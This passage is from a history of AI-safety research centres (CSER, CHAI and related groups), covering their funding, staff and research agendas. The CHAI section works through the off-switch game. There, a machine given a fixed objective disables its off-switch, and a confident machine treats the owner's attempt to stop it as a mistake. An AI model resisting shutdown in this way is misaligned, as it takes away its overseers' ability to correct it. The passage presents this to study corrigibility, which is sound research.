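Price dates CSER's existence from June 2012, when its website went up. On 25 November the University of Cambridge announced that a philosopher, a scientist and a software engineer had come together to propose a new centre. The founders had no premises, research staff or long-term funding, but the story was still widely reported. Hui (2012) opened her news report, *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, by asking whether computers could take over the world.

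In the university's announcement, Price admitted that some of the ideas could seem like science fiction. He thought it an additional danger if they stayed outside serious investigation for "sociological reasons", and he asked what better place there was than Cambridge to give them "prominence and academic respectability". The founders had the university's name but still had to find the money, whereas at Oxford James Martin's money had come before the institute.

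Soon after the announcement, Price contacted FHI at Oxford about joint applications. In January 2013 CSER and FHI asked the European Research Council to fund a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". The investigators were Price, Rees, Bostrom and Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist known for his work on sustainability and justice between generations. The application got through two rounds that year, and CSER expected to hire a full research team in spring 2014 if the bid succeeded. In spring 2015 it still had no team in place, so the bid most likely failed.

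Meanwhile, the founders recruited advisers, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers. Price told Hebden that they had chosen extremely well-respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness". The group had no publications, so it had to rely on its advisers' reputations for credibility.

Tallinn's seed donation covered CSER's running costs, paying for lectures, workshops, public outreach and the time staff spent writing grant applications. It also paid for part of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's time while he was still at FHI. He became CSER's acting manager in 2013, initially for six to twelve months, and FHI used the money to hire part-time help in his place. That same year, Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities began hosting CSER and providing logistical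 support.

Accounts of when Ó hÉigeartaigh moved differ by more than two years. Hebden says he joined in November 2012. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a case study written for a national assessment of research, dates his employment there from April 2015. He probably began helping soon after the announcement, worked on loan from Oxford for a time, and joined Cambridge's payroll only when CSER could afford a proper staff.

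In April 2015 Hebden still found the centre to be a network of people rather than a place. Ó hÉigeartaigh told her that people wrongly assume a university simply gives money to a centre with famous founders. By then he had raised enough from grants and individual donors for three postdoctoral researchers, who were due to start by the summer.

CSER's early events were often about biology, although a donor supporting the centre had come to existential risk through AI. It opened a monthly seminar series in 2015 with a debate on experiments that had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, multiplied the small chance of an escape by the deaths a pandemic could cause, possibly more than a billion. He concluded that a year of this research in one laboratory was equivalent to causing at least 2,000 deaths. Derek Smith of Cambridge,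 a co-author of the original study, replied that the world needed such work to know which mutations to watch for and whether its vaccines would help.

### Who paid for CSER

CSER drew on several kinds of funder, and the figures on record are uneven.

| Funder | Date | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | 2013 | Seed donation for staff time, events and fundraising |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | While Price was academic director | Managing Extreme Technological Risk project |
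| Survival and Flourishing Fund | By June 2022 | Over $200,000 |
| Carl Feinberg | Financial year 2025 | Multi-million-dollar endowment for a professorship |
| Academy of Medical Sciences | Current | Research on outbreaks of infectious disease |
| Minderoo Foundation | Current | Research on lethal humidity |

The investor John Templeton founded the Templeton charity, which did not originate in the rationalist community. *Huw Price*, a short profile from the Berggruen Institute, credits the charity with supporting Price's work under the project. The charity also published the journalist Richard Sergay's interviews with Price, Rees, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Catherine Rhodes, another CSER researcher, in a series on the impact of its work. The centre's staff grew. Shahar Avin joined in September 2015, and Rhodes, Simon Beard and Adrian Currie had followed by June 2016.

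The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money, most of it Tallinn's, on the advice of several recommenders. The total on the EA Forum, a little over $200,000 by mid-2022, would pay for a few researchers for a year and is tiny compared with Open Philanthropy's support for FHI. Tallinn's early gift mattered more for its timing, because CSER had no other way to pay a fundraiser when it arrived.

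Carl Feinberg, who made his fortune developing software for global markets, endowed the Rees Feinberg Professorship of Global Risk within CSER. Cambridge in America, which raises money for the university from alumni and friends in North America, calls his gift transformative in *Philanthropy Matters*. Feinberg had heard of the centre through his friend Rees. His worries include solar flares, failing power grids, pandemics, nuclear confrontation, climate change and "AI run amok". Nothing in his account connects him with LessWrong or effective altruism.

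The university invests an endowment and pays the professor from the returns, so the post does not end when a project does, as a grant-funded one can. Rees, who had helped to announce CSER thirteen years earlier, called the gift "a step towards establishing CSER as a permanent feature of the University". A professor can also act as principal investigator on other people's grants, a role for which CSER had previously relied on academics whose chairs were elsewhere in the university.

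### The Leverhulme Centre

Cambridge's clearest success with a conventional research funder was the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a body separate from CSER. In 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research in many disciplines, announced £10m for the centre. This was far more than CSER's plans involved earlier that year, when it was counting on three postdocs.

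CSER's *Huw Price* records that Price also became academic director of the new centre. His double role probably explains much of the application's appeal. The trust could fund a full professor with a secure post, and he could show that a group at Cambridge already brought philosophers, scientists and technologists together on the subject. The subject was also easier to propose than when FHI began. *Superintelligence* had been published by then, and Price, who was not a neutral judge of CSER's influence, told Hebden that concern about AI had become much more mainstream in two years, "partly thanks to CSER".

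The new centre's name also made the application more appealing. "The future of intelligence" leaves room for AI's possible benefits, so a trustee could vote for it without believing in the risk of human extinction. Tallinn contributed indirectly, through seed money that had kept CSER going while Price built a record he could draw on.

### Getting on with Cambridge

CSER had better protection at Cambridge than FHI had at Oxford. According to the University of Cambridge's *A Fair Go*, Trinity College and the philosophers Hugh Mellor and Jane Heal had made particularly generous gifts towards Price's chair, which will exist in perpetuity. Price did not need CSER's donors to pay his salary, and nobody could remove him by declining to renew a contract. Price, Rees and Dasgupta also knew whom to ask for things at Cambridge. Rees had been master of Trinity, and Dasgupta, who became CSER's chair,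 had worked at the university since 1992.

The choice of host also helped, because a research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities has less reason than a philosophy faculty to object when most of a group's staff are not philosophers. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran CSER day to day, had seen FHI's troubles with Oxford from the inside. It seems likely that he tried to do better at Cambridge, though the evidence is his later criticism of FHI rather than any record of how he dealt with Cambridge's officials.

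By 2021 the university was claiming CSER as an asset. It submitted *Existential Risk* to the Research Excellence Framework, which helps decide how much public research money British universities receive. Departments have to show effects outside academia, and Cambridge entered CSER's work under philosophy. Its philosophers therefore stood to gain from a centre like the one Oxford's philosophers found such a burden.

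The university wrote the case study to earn a high score, so its claims deserve some caution. In its best-supported example, a 2018 paper co-written by the doctoral student Natalie Jones recommended a parliamentary group for future generations. CSER researchers then set one up with MPs and peers, and the group's coordinator testified that it would not exist without their research.

The university is more generous to CSER in counting Dasgupta's contact with the Vatican as the centre's influence. Dasgupta co-organised a workshop there in May 2014 and spoke to the Pope about climate change. CSER had no research team at that point, and Dasgupta, who had been an eminent economist for decades, would probably have had the Vatican's attention anyway.

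In the case study, the university also credits CSER with changing how AI companies publish. In 2018, researchers at CSER and FHI produced a joint report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which suggested that developers might need to assess risks before releasing results. OpenAI delayed releasing some of its results in early 2019, and the university presents this as following CSER's recommendation. The timing fits, but OpenAI could have made the decision independently.

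The University of Cambridge's *Spotlight on cultivation* credits the Feinberg gift to cooperation between CSER's former and current directors, the university's development office and Cambridge in America. Most of what is known about CSER's relations with the university comes from fundraising and assessment documents, where nobody would bring up a dispute. Still, Cambridge has continued to hire and raise money for CSER, while Oxford froze hiring and fundraising at FHI.

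### CSER in 2026

S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, became director of CSER in March 2025. She works on nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects humanity's ability to govern catastrophic risks. Her predecessor, Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, took over from the interim director, Ó hÉigeartaigh, in July 2023. According to *New CSER Director*, Ó hÉigeartaigh stayed on to concentrate on AI governance and safety. Neither Amadae nor Connelly came from the rationalist community's organisations. Price is no longer academic director of the Leverhulme Centre.

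CSER now recruits through Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity and has become a teaching department of sorts. In 2024 it advertised for two assistant professors to lead a master's degree in Global Risk and Resilience, with the first students due in October 2025. The job notice, the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk)*, calls the degree the world's first full-time postgraduate course in existential risk studies. The institute then sought another assistant professor to start by September 2026, and the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience* describes the degree as popular. These posts are fixed-term, so CSER still faces the risk that undid FHI, but a degree course gives a university a reason to replace teachers who leave.

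AI is one of several subjects that CSER studies. Of the six publications on which Cambridge based its 2021 case study, only one was mainly about AI. Two concerned sustainability and climate, and the others dealt with classifying catastrophes, fairness between generations and creativity in science. The two CSER projects listed in the University of Cambridge's *Currently Active Grants in AHSS* are on disease outbreaks and lethal humidity. The university calls that list a sample, so CSER may also have grants for AI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's move in 2023 suggests that the AI work continued. David Krueger also ran an AI-safety laboratory at Cambridge, outside CSER, before he went to Montreal.

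Tallinn has described CSER's breadth as a virtue. According to Chace's *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast*, Tallinn calls CSER a "broad-spectrum antibiotic" and says it is more academic, and therefore slower, than the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2014. He remains on CSER's advisory board, according to CSER's *Jaan Tallinn*.

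## A textbook author with staff from the community: Berkeley from 2016

Stuart Russell waited for funding before announcing the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, unlike the founders of CSER, who announced their centre before they had the money for it. Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce a new centre without substantial extra funding. When CHAI opened in August 2016, it had $5,555,550 to spend over five years.

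Russell had made his career in mainstream AI research. He joined the Berkeley faculty after finishing his doctorate at Stanford in 1986 and later chaired the department of electrical engineering and computer sciences. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook used at more than 1,300 universities in 118 countries, according to CHAI's *Our People*. He had also come to share the rationalists' main worry. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) quotes him calling safe AI "the essential task of our age", a phrase he borrowed from Nick Bostrom.

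Seven other professors joined Russell as co-investigators and collaborators. Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan worked on robotics and machine learning at Berkeley, and Tom Griffiths was a psychologist there. The other four were computer scientists at Cornell and Michigan. CHAI became part of the Berkeley AI Research Lab, and most of its junior researchers were doctoral students whom these professors would have supervised anyway. Because CHAI could admit computer scientists to a computer science department, it avoided the difficulty FHI had in persuading a philosophy faculty to appoint people who were not philosophers.

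### Open Philanthropy's case for the grant

Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* gives the donor's reasons for funding the centre. Open Philanthropy hoped it would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps turn their careers towards it, and would let those already working on the subject give it more time. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would establish AI safety as a normal part of machine learning. Open Philanthropy was studying how philanthropists had built other academic fields, and had the impression that those who succeeded had very often paid for new centres.

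The donor chose Russell because he seemed more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. It also thought he was a good communicator with a good reputation throughout the field. Few professors in 2016 had both his standing and his concern about these risks.

Russell thought the centre could spend between $1.5m and $2m in its first year and eventually about $7m a year. He already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and $1.5m, spread over ten years, from the Leverhulme Trust, which had just paid for the new centre at Cambridge. Most of this money was already allocated or soon would be. He had also applied to the US National Science Foundation for $7m to $10m over ten years. Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the result because it was months away and the competition was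 strong. It knew of no other funder likely to give the centre substantial money soon.

Open Philanthropy published much less criticism of CHAI than of FHI the following year. Its caution about Berkeley appears mainly in a forecast. It gave only a 50% chance that the centre would meet two modest targets within two years: spending at least $2m a year, and having a reasonably good reputation in the view of at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. The grant averaged only $1.1m a year, so Russell would have had to use the money early or find more elsewhere to reach the spending target.

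Berkeley staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's account before it went online, which may have softened it. But most of the obvious objections to a new centre did not apply here, because Russell had a permanent post, students and respected colleagues. Even if the centre had failed, the money would have paid for work by good researchers.

### What people from the community did

Andrew Critch is the clearest link between CHAI and the rationalist community. He had earned a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley, worked as an algorithmic trader at Jane Street and then become a research fellow at MIRI. The newsletter item about his leave from MIRI, quoted in Timelines, does not describe what he did to launch CHAI. Critch is often called a co-founder of CFAR, but his CHAI biography mentions MIRI and not CFAR.

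His research is easier to trace than his part in the launch. With David Krueger he wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, an attempt to list nearly every way AI could cause an existential catastrophe, including through systems less capable than a superintelligence. One neglected danger it describes is that AI systems built by different people might interact in ways nobody had studied. Russell (2022) wrote in *CHAI Progress Report* that this subject would be a significant part of the centre's future work. So a former MIRI researcher helped to set the centre's agenda, although the professors remained in charge of it.

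Two of Russell's doctoral students gave CHAI further contact with the community's readers. Rohin Shah began by emailing a weekly summary of AI alignment research within the centre, and in April 2018 he announced on LessWrong that it was open to the public. Daniel Filan, who describes himself as interested in effective altruism, launched a podcast in December 2020 on research into existential risk from AI. His first three guests were Critch, Shah and Adam Gleave, all from CHAI. The newsletter and podcast brought university research to people who might otherwise have read only the forum, though producing them does not make either student a member of the rationalist community.

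Fewer of CHAI's managers came from the community. Mark Nitzberg, the executive director, had founded a computer-vision company and worked for Amazon after it bought the business. Rosie Campbell, who became assistant director in October 2017, came from the BBC's research department. BERI, the charity Critch helped launch, employs Russell's executive assistant, who works at the centre.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

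Russell objects to what he calls the "standard model" of AI, in which engineers fix an objective in advance and the machine pursues it. His favourite example is social media, where algorithms choose posts to maximise users' engagement and, he argues, have driven people towards extremes. In CHAI's alternative, the machine's purpose is to help people bring about the future they prefer. The machine is uncertain what they prefer and treats their behaviour as evidence.

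The assistance game is the mathematical form of this idea. It has two players, a human and a machine, who receive the same score, but only the human knows what earns points. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student, described the game in 2016 with his advisers Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, and they called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers a person's goal by watching what the person does. In the cooperative version, the person can also choose actions that teach the machine, which is likely to be much faster.

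The same four researchers then used a simplified game to study whether a machine would let someone switch it off. Suppose a household machine is clearing an attic and finds a box of old letters. It estimates a 60% chance that the owner wants them gone and a 40% chance that she treasures them. Throwing them out earns 10 points in the first case and loses 10 in the second. The owner knows which is true. The machine can disable its off-switch and throw the letters out, switch itself off, or announce its plan and leave the switch within her reach.

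| Machine's choice | She wants them gone (60%) | She treasures them (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the switch and act | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announce the plan and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the owner lets a good plan go ahead and stops a bad one. It earns the machine 4 points more than acting at once, and the whole gain comes from the machine's doubt about whether its plan is good. Under the standard model, an engineer might instead have told the machine that every cleared box earns 10 points. If that machine expected the owner to press the switch 40% of the time, it would value waiting at 6 points and disabling the switch at 10, so it would disable the switch, without any ill will towards her.

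The calculation so far assumes that the owner never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 10 × (0.6 − *e*), which is more than the 2 points for acting only if *e* is below 40%. More generally, let *p* be the machine's probability that its plan is good, and assume *p* is above one half. Waiting is worth 10 × (*p* − *e*) and acting is worth 10 × (2*p* − 1), so the machine defers when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, meaning that it considers the owner less likely to be wrong than itself.

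Her decision is also evidence. If she errs 10% of the time and presses the switch, the machine should raise its probability that she treasures the letters from 40% to about 86%. It would now lose about 7 points on average by throwing them out, so it has no reason to resist.

But the argument gets weaker as the machine learns. Once it is 99% sure of its plan, it will defer only to an owner who errs less than 1% of the time. This does no harm on average if its confidence is justified. But if its designers never allowed for people keeping things for sentimental reasons, the machine can be very confident and wrong, and it will treat the owner's attempt to stop it as a mistake. Yudkowsky has raised this objection to the approach, arguing that a machine that believes it has learned everything it can about someone's wishes has no further reason to defer to that person.

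Russell claims only that machines built on these principles are provably beneficial "under some conditions", and CHAI's researchers have worked on what those conditions are. In 2017 Smitha Milli, another doctoral student, wrote *Should Robots be Obedient?* with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell. Others studied people who are unsure of their own preferences or whose feedback contains errors. The problem is harder still with many people, because their wishes conflict and some may misstate what they want to get more of it.

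### How this differs from MIRI's work

MIRI wanted a machine that would accept correction even if its understanding of human values was wrong. CHAI tried to derive that willingness from the machine's uncertainty about those values. MIRI's aim is more ambitious, and it covers the case where the off-switch argument fails. But researchers can write CHAI's version as a decision problem, solve small cases and test the solutions on people.

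Earlier solutions of the assistance game assumed that both players were perfectly rational and could agree on a strategy beforehand. Jaime Fernández Fisac, one of the early doctoral students, and colleagues including Dragan, Griffiths and Hadfield-Menell instead used models from cognitive science, in which the human acts partly to teach and the robot knows that this teacher is imperfect. Their results suggested that such robots make more capable partners.

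Much of MIRI's work in those years was about idealised reasoners rather than robots. One problem it studied was logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to prove. Its work still overlapped with CHAI's. CHAI lists logical uncertainty among Critch's interests, along with game theory for programs that can read one another's source code, and Russell credits the centre with results on how formal reasoning can lead to cooperation.

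The groups also wrote for different readers. Russell wanted his approach to become normal in AI research rather than stay within what he called a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". His centre, CHAI, therefore sent most of its papers to the most selective conferences on machine learning, AI and robotics. It reported 54 papers in the 18 months to the end of 2021.

Many of these papers covered subjects other than assistance games. In one of the centre's best-known results, Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat Go-playing systems that were stronger than any human. Russell (2023) writes in *Progress Report* that it won with a silly strategy that no human player would fall for. The result supports a simpler point than the off-switch game does: a system can play superbly in ordinary games and still have a gross weakness that nobody has noticed. Jonathan Stray,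 a senior scientist with a background in journalism, worked on the algorithms that recommend news and posts, and co-wrote a brief that was cited in the US Supreme Court's hearing on platform liability.

### Adding up the money

Open Philanthropy supported CHAI directly three times. After the launch grant, it gave $200,000 in 2019 for two years of research by graduate students and postdocs. Daniel Dewey, a former FHI researcher, investigated that grant. In 2021, Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $11,955,246 over five years. Nick Beckstead investigated the renewal, as he had the 2017 grant to FHI. The EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* gives totals up to June 2022 for the other two funders in the table.

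| Funder | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 2016 | $5,555,550 | Launch, over five years |
| Open Philanthropy | 2019 | $200,000 | Graduate students and postdocs |
| Open Philanthropy | 2021 | $11,955,246 | More research and student training, over five years |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | By June 2022 | Nearly $780,000 | Support for the centre |
| Effective Altruism Funds | By June 2022 | Over $120,000 | Includes $48,000 for research engineers |

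The three Open Philanthropy grants come to $17,710,796, which is 95% of the table's total of about $18.6m. The share falls to about 85% if the total includes the $2.1m that Russell had from the Future of Life Institute, DARPA and the Leverhulme Trust in 2016, though that money was for his own research and his students'. The total leaves out anything the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave after June 2022.

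The forum's figure for Open Philanthropy is lower, at just over $17.1m. Open Philanthropy changed the amount of the 2021 grant in April 2024, almost two years after the forum's count. If that change added about $600,000, it would explain the gap. The $48,000 for engineers came from the Long-Term Future Fund, according to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021).

Some further support went through BERI and is not in the table, including Open Philanthropy grants of $250,000 for engineers and $500,000 for interns.

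The renewal more than doubled average yearly funding, from $1.1m to $2.4m. That suggests Open Philanthropy was satisfied with the centre's reputation, whether or not its forecast came true. But the new average was only about a third of the $7m a year Russell had hoped for. His application to the National Science Foundation most likely failed, since in 2022 he still described gifts as CHAI's main support. The foundation did pay for a workshop on provably safe AI in October 2022, which brought 51 people to Berkeley and was the first CHAI workshop with government funding.

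The five-year renewal from 2021 ends in 2026, unless the 2024 change also extended it. No successor is on record. Open Philanthropy has meanwhile funded individual laboratories at Berkeley. In February 2025 it recommended $775,000 for Dragan's InterACT Lab, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*. Open Philanthropy also lists $2,587,634 over three years for computing power in the laboratory of Jacob Steinhardt, a CHAI affiliate. These gifts help people around the centre but do not pay for its staff or its students in general. The donor may now prefer to choose particular laboratories, or these two may simply have needed money.

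### The centre in 2026

Russell still heads CHAI's list of faculty, with Nitzberg as executive director and Sarah Otis as assistant director. The centre has 10 faculty members, 7 research fellows and 21 graduate students, 20 of them doctoral students. In April 2022 it had 9 faculty investigators and roughly 25 doctoral students. The network around the centre has grown more than the centre itself, which lists 30 affiliates, among them Krueger and Owain Evans, who used to work at FHI.

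These numbers are probably a little high because CHAI does not keep every entry up to date. It still lists the psychologist Tania Lombrozo as a Berkeley professor who will move to Princeton in July 2018. Critch is still a research scientist at CHAI, but only part-time, and he spends most of his working time running a company, Encultured AI. Because his role has shrunk and the executive team comes from outside the community, CHAI in 2026 is less closely connected to MIRI's circle than it was at its launch.

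### Where the students and staff went

CHAI publishes short biographies of 22 alumni but no totals. Sorting them by the most recent post listed gives the following picture.

| Destination | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI developers | 7 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Google |
| Other companies | 2 | Cruise, Hortus AI |
| University faculty | 5 | MIT, Princeton, Stanford |
| AI-safety non-profits | 5 | FAR AI, the Center for AI Safety, METR, MATS |
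| Further study | 2 | Oxford, MIT |
| No current post given | 1 | |

The list is incomplete. Russell also names Andrea Bajcsy, who became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, among the graduates of 2022 and 2023. Scott Emmons earned his doctorate under Russell and went to DeepMind, but CHAI counts him as an affiliate. Beth Barnes, from the first group of interns in 2017, later founded METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

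Some CHAI researchers became professors soon after the centre opened. In July 2020 CHAI (2020) announced that Hadfield-Menell was going to MIT, Fisac to Princeton and Shah to DeepMind. All three had begun their doctorates before the centre existed, as had Dorsa Sadigh, who went to Stanford. The other two professors in the table, Karthika Mohan and Erdem Bıyık, were postdocs at CHAI. So none of the five professors started a doctorate at Berkeley after CHAI opened, and the centre may have played only a small part in their careers. Bıyık had been Sadigh's student at Stanford, so a second generation of academics was already taking up the subject.

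Most students who started in 2016 or later left universities. Michael Dennis went to DeepMind, Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins to OpenAI, and Milli to Meta. Gleave founded FAR AI, a non-profit that does technical safety research, and Vael Gates joined him there after a period at Stanford. Dan Hendrycks became director of the Center for AI Safety. Many of them might have left academia regardless of who trained them, because AI companies were hiring heavily and could offer computing power that no university had.

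Open Philanthropy had hoped that more people would work on AI safety and that the subject would gain a secure place in universities. The alumni are better evidence of the first than of the second. Shah, for example, began his doctorate on software that writes programs, joined CHAI in his fourth year after becoming convinced that safe AI mattered, and now works on DeepMind's safety team. He might have ended up there without a centre at Berkeley, but the centre let him change subject without changing university, which is what Open Philanthropy had said it was paying for.

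## Groups led by former members of the community

Jacob Steinhardt, a CHAI affiliate, runs his own laboratory at Berkeley. As a professor, he can act as principal investigator, whereas Andrew Critch worked in Stuart Russell's centre. David Krueger in Montreal, Jan Kulveit in Prague and Scott Aaronson in Austin also lead groups. All four group leaders have documented ties to the rationalist community.

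The term "former member" fits the leaders of these groups only loosely. Steinhardt and Kulveit have worked at summer camps that grew out of the community. Steinhardt comes closest of the four to having left, but what he gave up was a theory of statistics. Krueger has posted on LessWrong, which ties him to the community but doesn't prove he was a member. Aaronson first called himself a Rationalist in 2025, after a donor had agreed to pay for his group, so he is a recent member rather than a former one.

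### A summer camp and a post in statistics

In 2012 Steinhardt helped found the Summer Program in Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), a two-week camp for 30 to 35 mathematically gifted high-school students. *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt* (Kumar, 2016) names his co-founders as Critch, Anna Salamon, Yan Zhang and Paul Christiano. The instructors teach common errors of reasoning and discuss effective altruism with the students, and Steinhardt taught machine learning. While he was a doctoral student at Stanford, the Future of Life Institute recommended $88,050 for the camp under his name. Critch came from MIRI and Salamon from CFAR, so Steinhardt's role in founding SPARC is reasonable evidence of a tie to the rationalist community.

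In January 2014 he also talked with MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, about how the institute presented its research and which problems it might work on.

In a LessWrong post, *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, Steinhardt argued against the view that Bayesian methods are always the best way to learn from evidence. That view was close to the centre of Eliezer Yudkowsky's teaching, and Steinhardt had been firmly convinced of it two years earlier. He called losing that certainty "life-altering".

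His favourite example is a man at the races who can see how a billion other people bet before he places his own money. He can be sure of doing almost as well as the best of them, though not of winning, since perhaps none of them knows anything about horses. One method is to trust everyone equally at the start, divide his stake according to that trust, and shift trust away from the losers after each race. If a bettor can lose between 0 and 1 on each race, a standard result is that, however the races turn out, his average loss after *T* races will exceed that of the best of *n* other bettors by at most √(ln *n* / (2*T*)). With a billion other bettors, that limit is about 0.10 after 1,000 races and 0.03 after 10,000.

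Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Steinhardt had missed the point. He saw Bayesianism as a background theory that explains why a good method works, whatever its inventor calls it. Steinhardt had conceded that, under one way of measuring error, a method of this kind is ordinary Bayesian updating. Yudkowsky also asked how the method would cope with a self-improving AI that had always produced smiles by making people happy, until it became clever enough to act differently. This was a fair challenge, because the bettor does about as well as his best adviser, and so does badly if every adviser is wrong about a new situation.

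Steinhardt studied the related problem of how to tell whether a system is making mistakes in unfamiliar conditions when nobody has supplied the right answers. In a 2016 paper, he and his supervisor, Percy Liang, showed that this is possible if the data contain three sources of evidence that are independent of one another once the true answer is fixed.

As a simplified example, suppose tests A, B and C each answer yes or no, do better than guessing, and are equally likely to be wrong whether the correct answer is yes or no. A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 66%, and B and C 62%. Doubling each figure and subtracting one gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If the errors are independent, each of these numbers is the product of two tests' scores, where 0 means guessing and 1 means never wrong. A's score squared is therefore 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64. Its score is 0.8, which means it is right 90%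 of the time. This calculation doesn't require knowing any of the correct answers, but if all three tests share a blind spot, they will agree on wrong answers.

A statistics department could judge such work without taking a view on human extinction. SCAI's *Jacob STEINHARDT* (2025) traces his ordinary academic path from MIT to Stanford and then Berkeley, with a period as a research scientist at OpenAI. His best-known work is probably MMLU, which LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt* calls the most common benchmark of what AI systems can do. He also co-wrote a 2023 paper on the "tuned lens", a tool for looking inside language models. These models pass text through many layers, and only the last layer produces a prediction of the next word. The tuned lens fits a simple formula to each earlier layer so that researchers can read a provisional prediction there and watch it change from layer to layer. According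 to *Jacob Steinhardt*, a profile from the non-profit FAR AI, the researchers tested it on models with up to 20 billion parameters and found it more reliable than an earlier method.

In December 2019, after his appointment, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,111,000 over three years so that he could pay students, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* also lists $53,983 in 2021 for developing a course, and Open Philanthropy lists an undated $100,000 for running the laboratory. These grants and the computing grant of May 2025 total $3,852,617, about two-thirds of it for computing. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* also mentions support in March 2022, which may be the undated $100,000 or a further grant.

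Steinhardt was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy while he was still an assistant professor, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*. He has also received money from outside this circle, through a 2023 Early Career Fellowship from AI2050, a programme of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Jacob Steinhardt*. He is now an associate professor and the chief executive of Transluce, a non-profit he co-founded to build public tools for understanding AI systems.

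Zhang, another SPARC founder, also has a university post. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $39,000 to San José State University for his research on AI forecasting and governance, which might help one professor with a project but would not pay for a laboratory.

### From Cambridge to Montreal

Krueger trained in deep learning at the University of Montreal, where Yoshua Bengio was one of his supervisors, and became an assistant professor at Cambridge in 2021. Donors began supporting his laboratory almost immediately. ARM Fund's *David Krueger* lists $200,000 in start-up money for computing, dated 15 February 2021. At the time, his group had fewer than two graphics processors per member, none of them state-of-the-art. The money was also meant to build the field. According to the listing, a professor with a laboratory could train a steady supply of safety researchers.

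Open Philanthropy first supported his research in April 2021, probably with the $250,000 over four years that Good Ventures says went to Cambridge for his work. Open Philanthropy also paid BERI $140,050 to support its collaboration with him. His collaborator Usman Anwar received £5,000, and Lauro Langosco, one of his doctoral students, had an Open Philanthropy fellowship. Excluding the fellowship, these awards total just under $600,000.

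In April 2022 Krueger also received part of a much larger round, worth $16,604,737. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists 24 recipients, including David Blei of Columbia, Chelsea Finn and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, and Dan Klein of Berkeley. Most were established academics at well-known universities. Krueger was one of many professors who applied, and his LessWrong posts did not obviously set him apart from the others.

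David Scott Krueger of Mila lists *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* first among his publications. The paper is one of the main products of his collaborations. Its lead author, Anwar, received a £5,000 grant for research with Krueger.

Krueger moved back to Montreal in 2024, where he is an assistant professor and a core member of Mila, the city's AI institute. He is also affiliated with CHAI and CSER. According to CIFAR's *David Krueger*, he became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in 2025 under the country's national AI strategy. The chair gives him a source of support outside effective altruism. Schmidt Sciences' *David Krueger* also lists him in its programme on trustworthy AI. Like Steinhardt, he has started a non-profit outside the university. The organisation, Evitable, educates the public about the risks of AI, according to Democracy Now!'s *David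 Krueger*.

### A new host in Prague

Kulveit, who led FHI's COVID-19 forecasting project, worked at Oxford from 2018 to 2023. He now leads the Alignment of Complex Systems group at the Center for Theoretical Study in Prague, which Charles University runs jointly with the Czech Academy of Sciences.

Kulveit is connected to the community through another summer camp. Longterm Wiki's *ASPR 2025 Team* lists him on the staff of a camp that combines AI research with rationality and education. The camp is one of several run by FABRIC. Another of these, ESPR, was inspired by SPARC. So the community that Steinhardt helped build among American teenagers had a European branch by the time Kulveit set up in Prague. Tomáš Gavenčiak, a researcher at Charles University interested in how machines learn human values, has taught at ESPR, according to the camp's staff page.

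Open Philanthropy recommended $1,436,000 over two years to FABRIC for the camps, so this money should not count as funding for Kulveit's research group.

Of the four leaders, Kulveit seems to have come closest to taking an existing research programme to a host willing to house it. Bostrom had done much the same at Oxford with James Martin's money. The arrangement appeals to hosts because they gain a research group without creating a permanent professorship, but it depends on how well the two sides get on.

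### A tenured professor joins late

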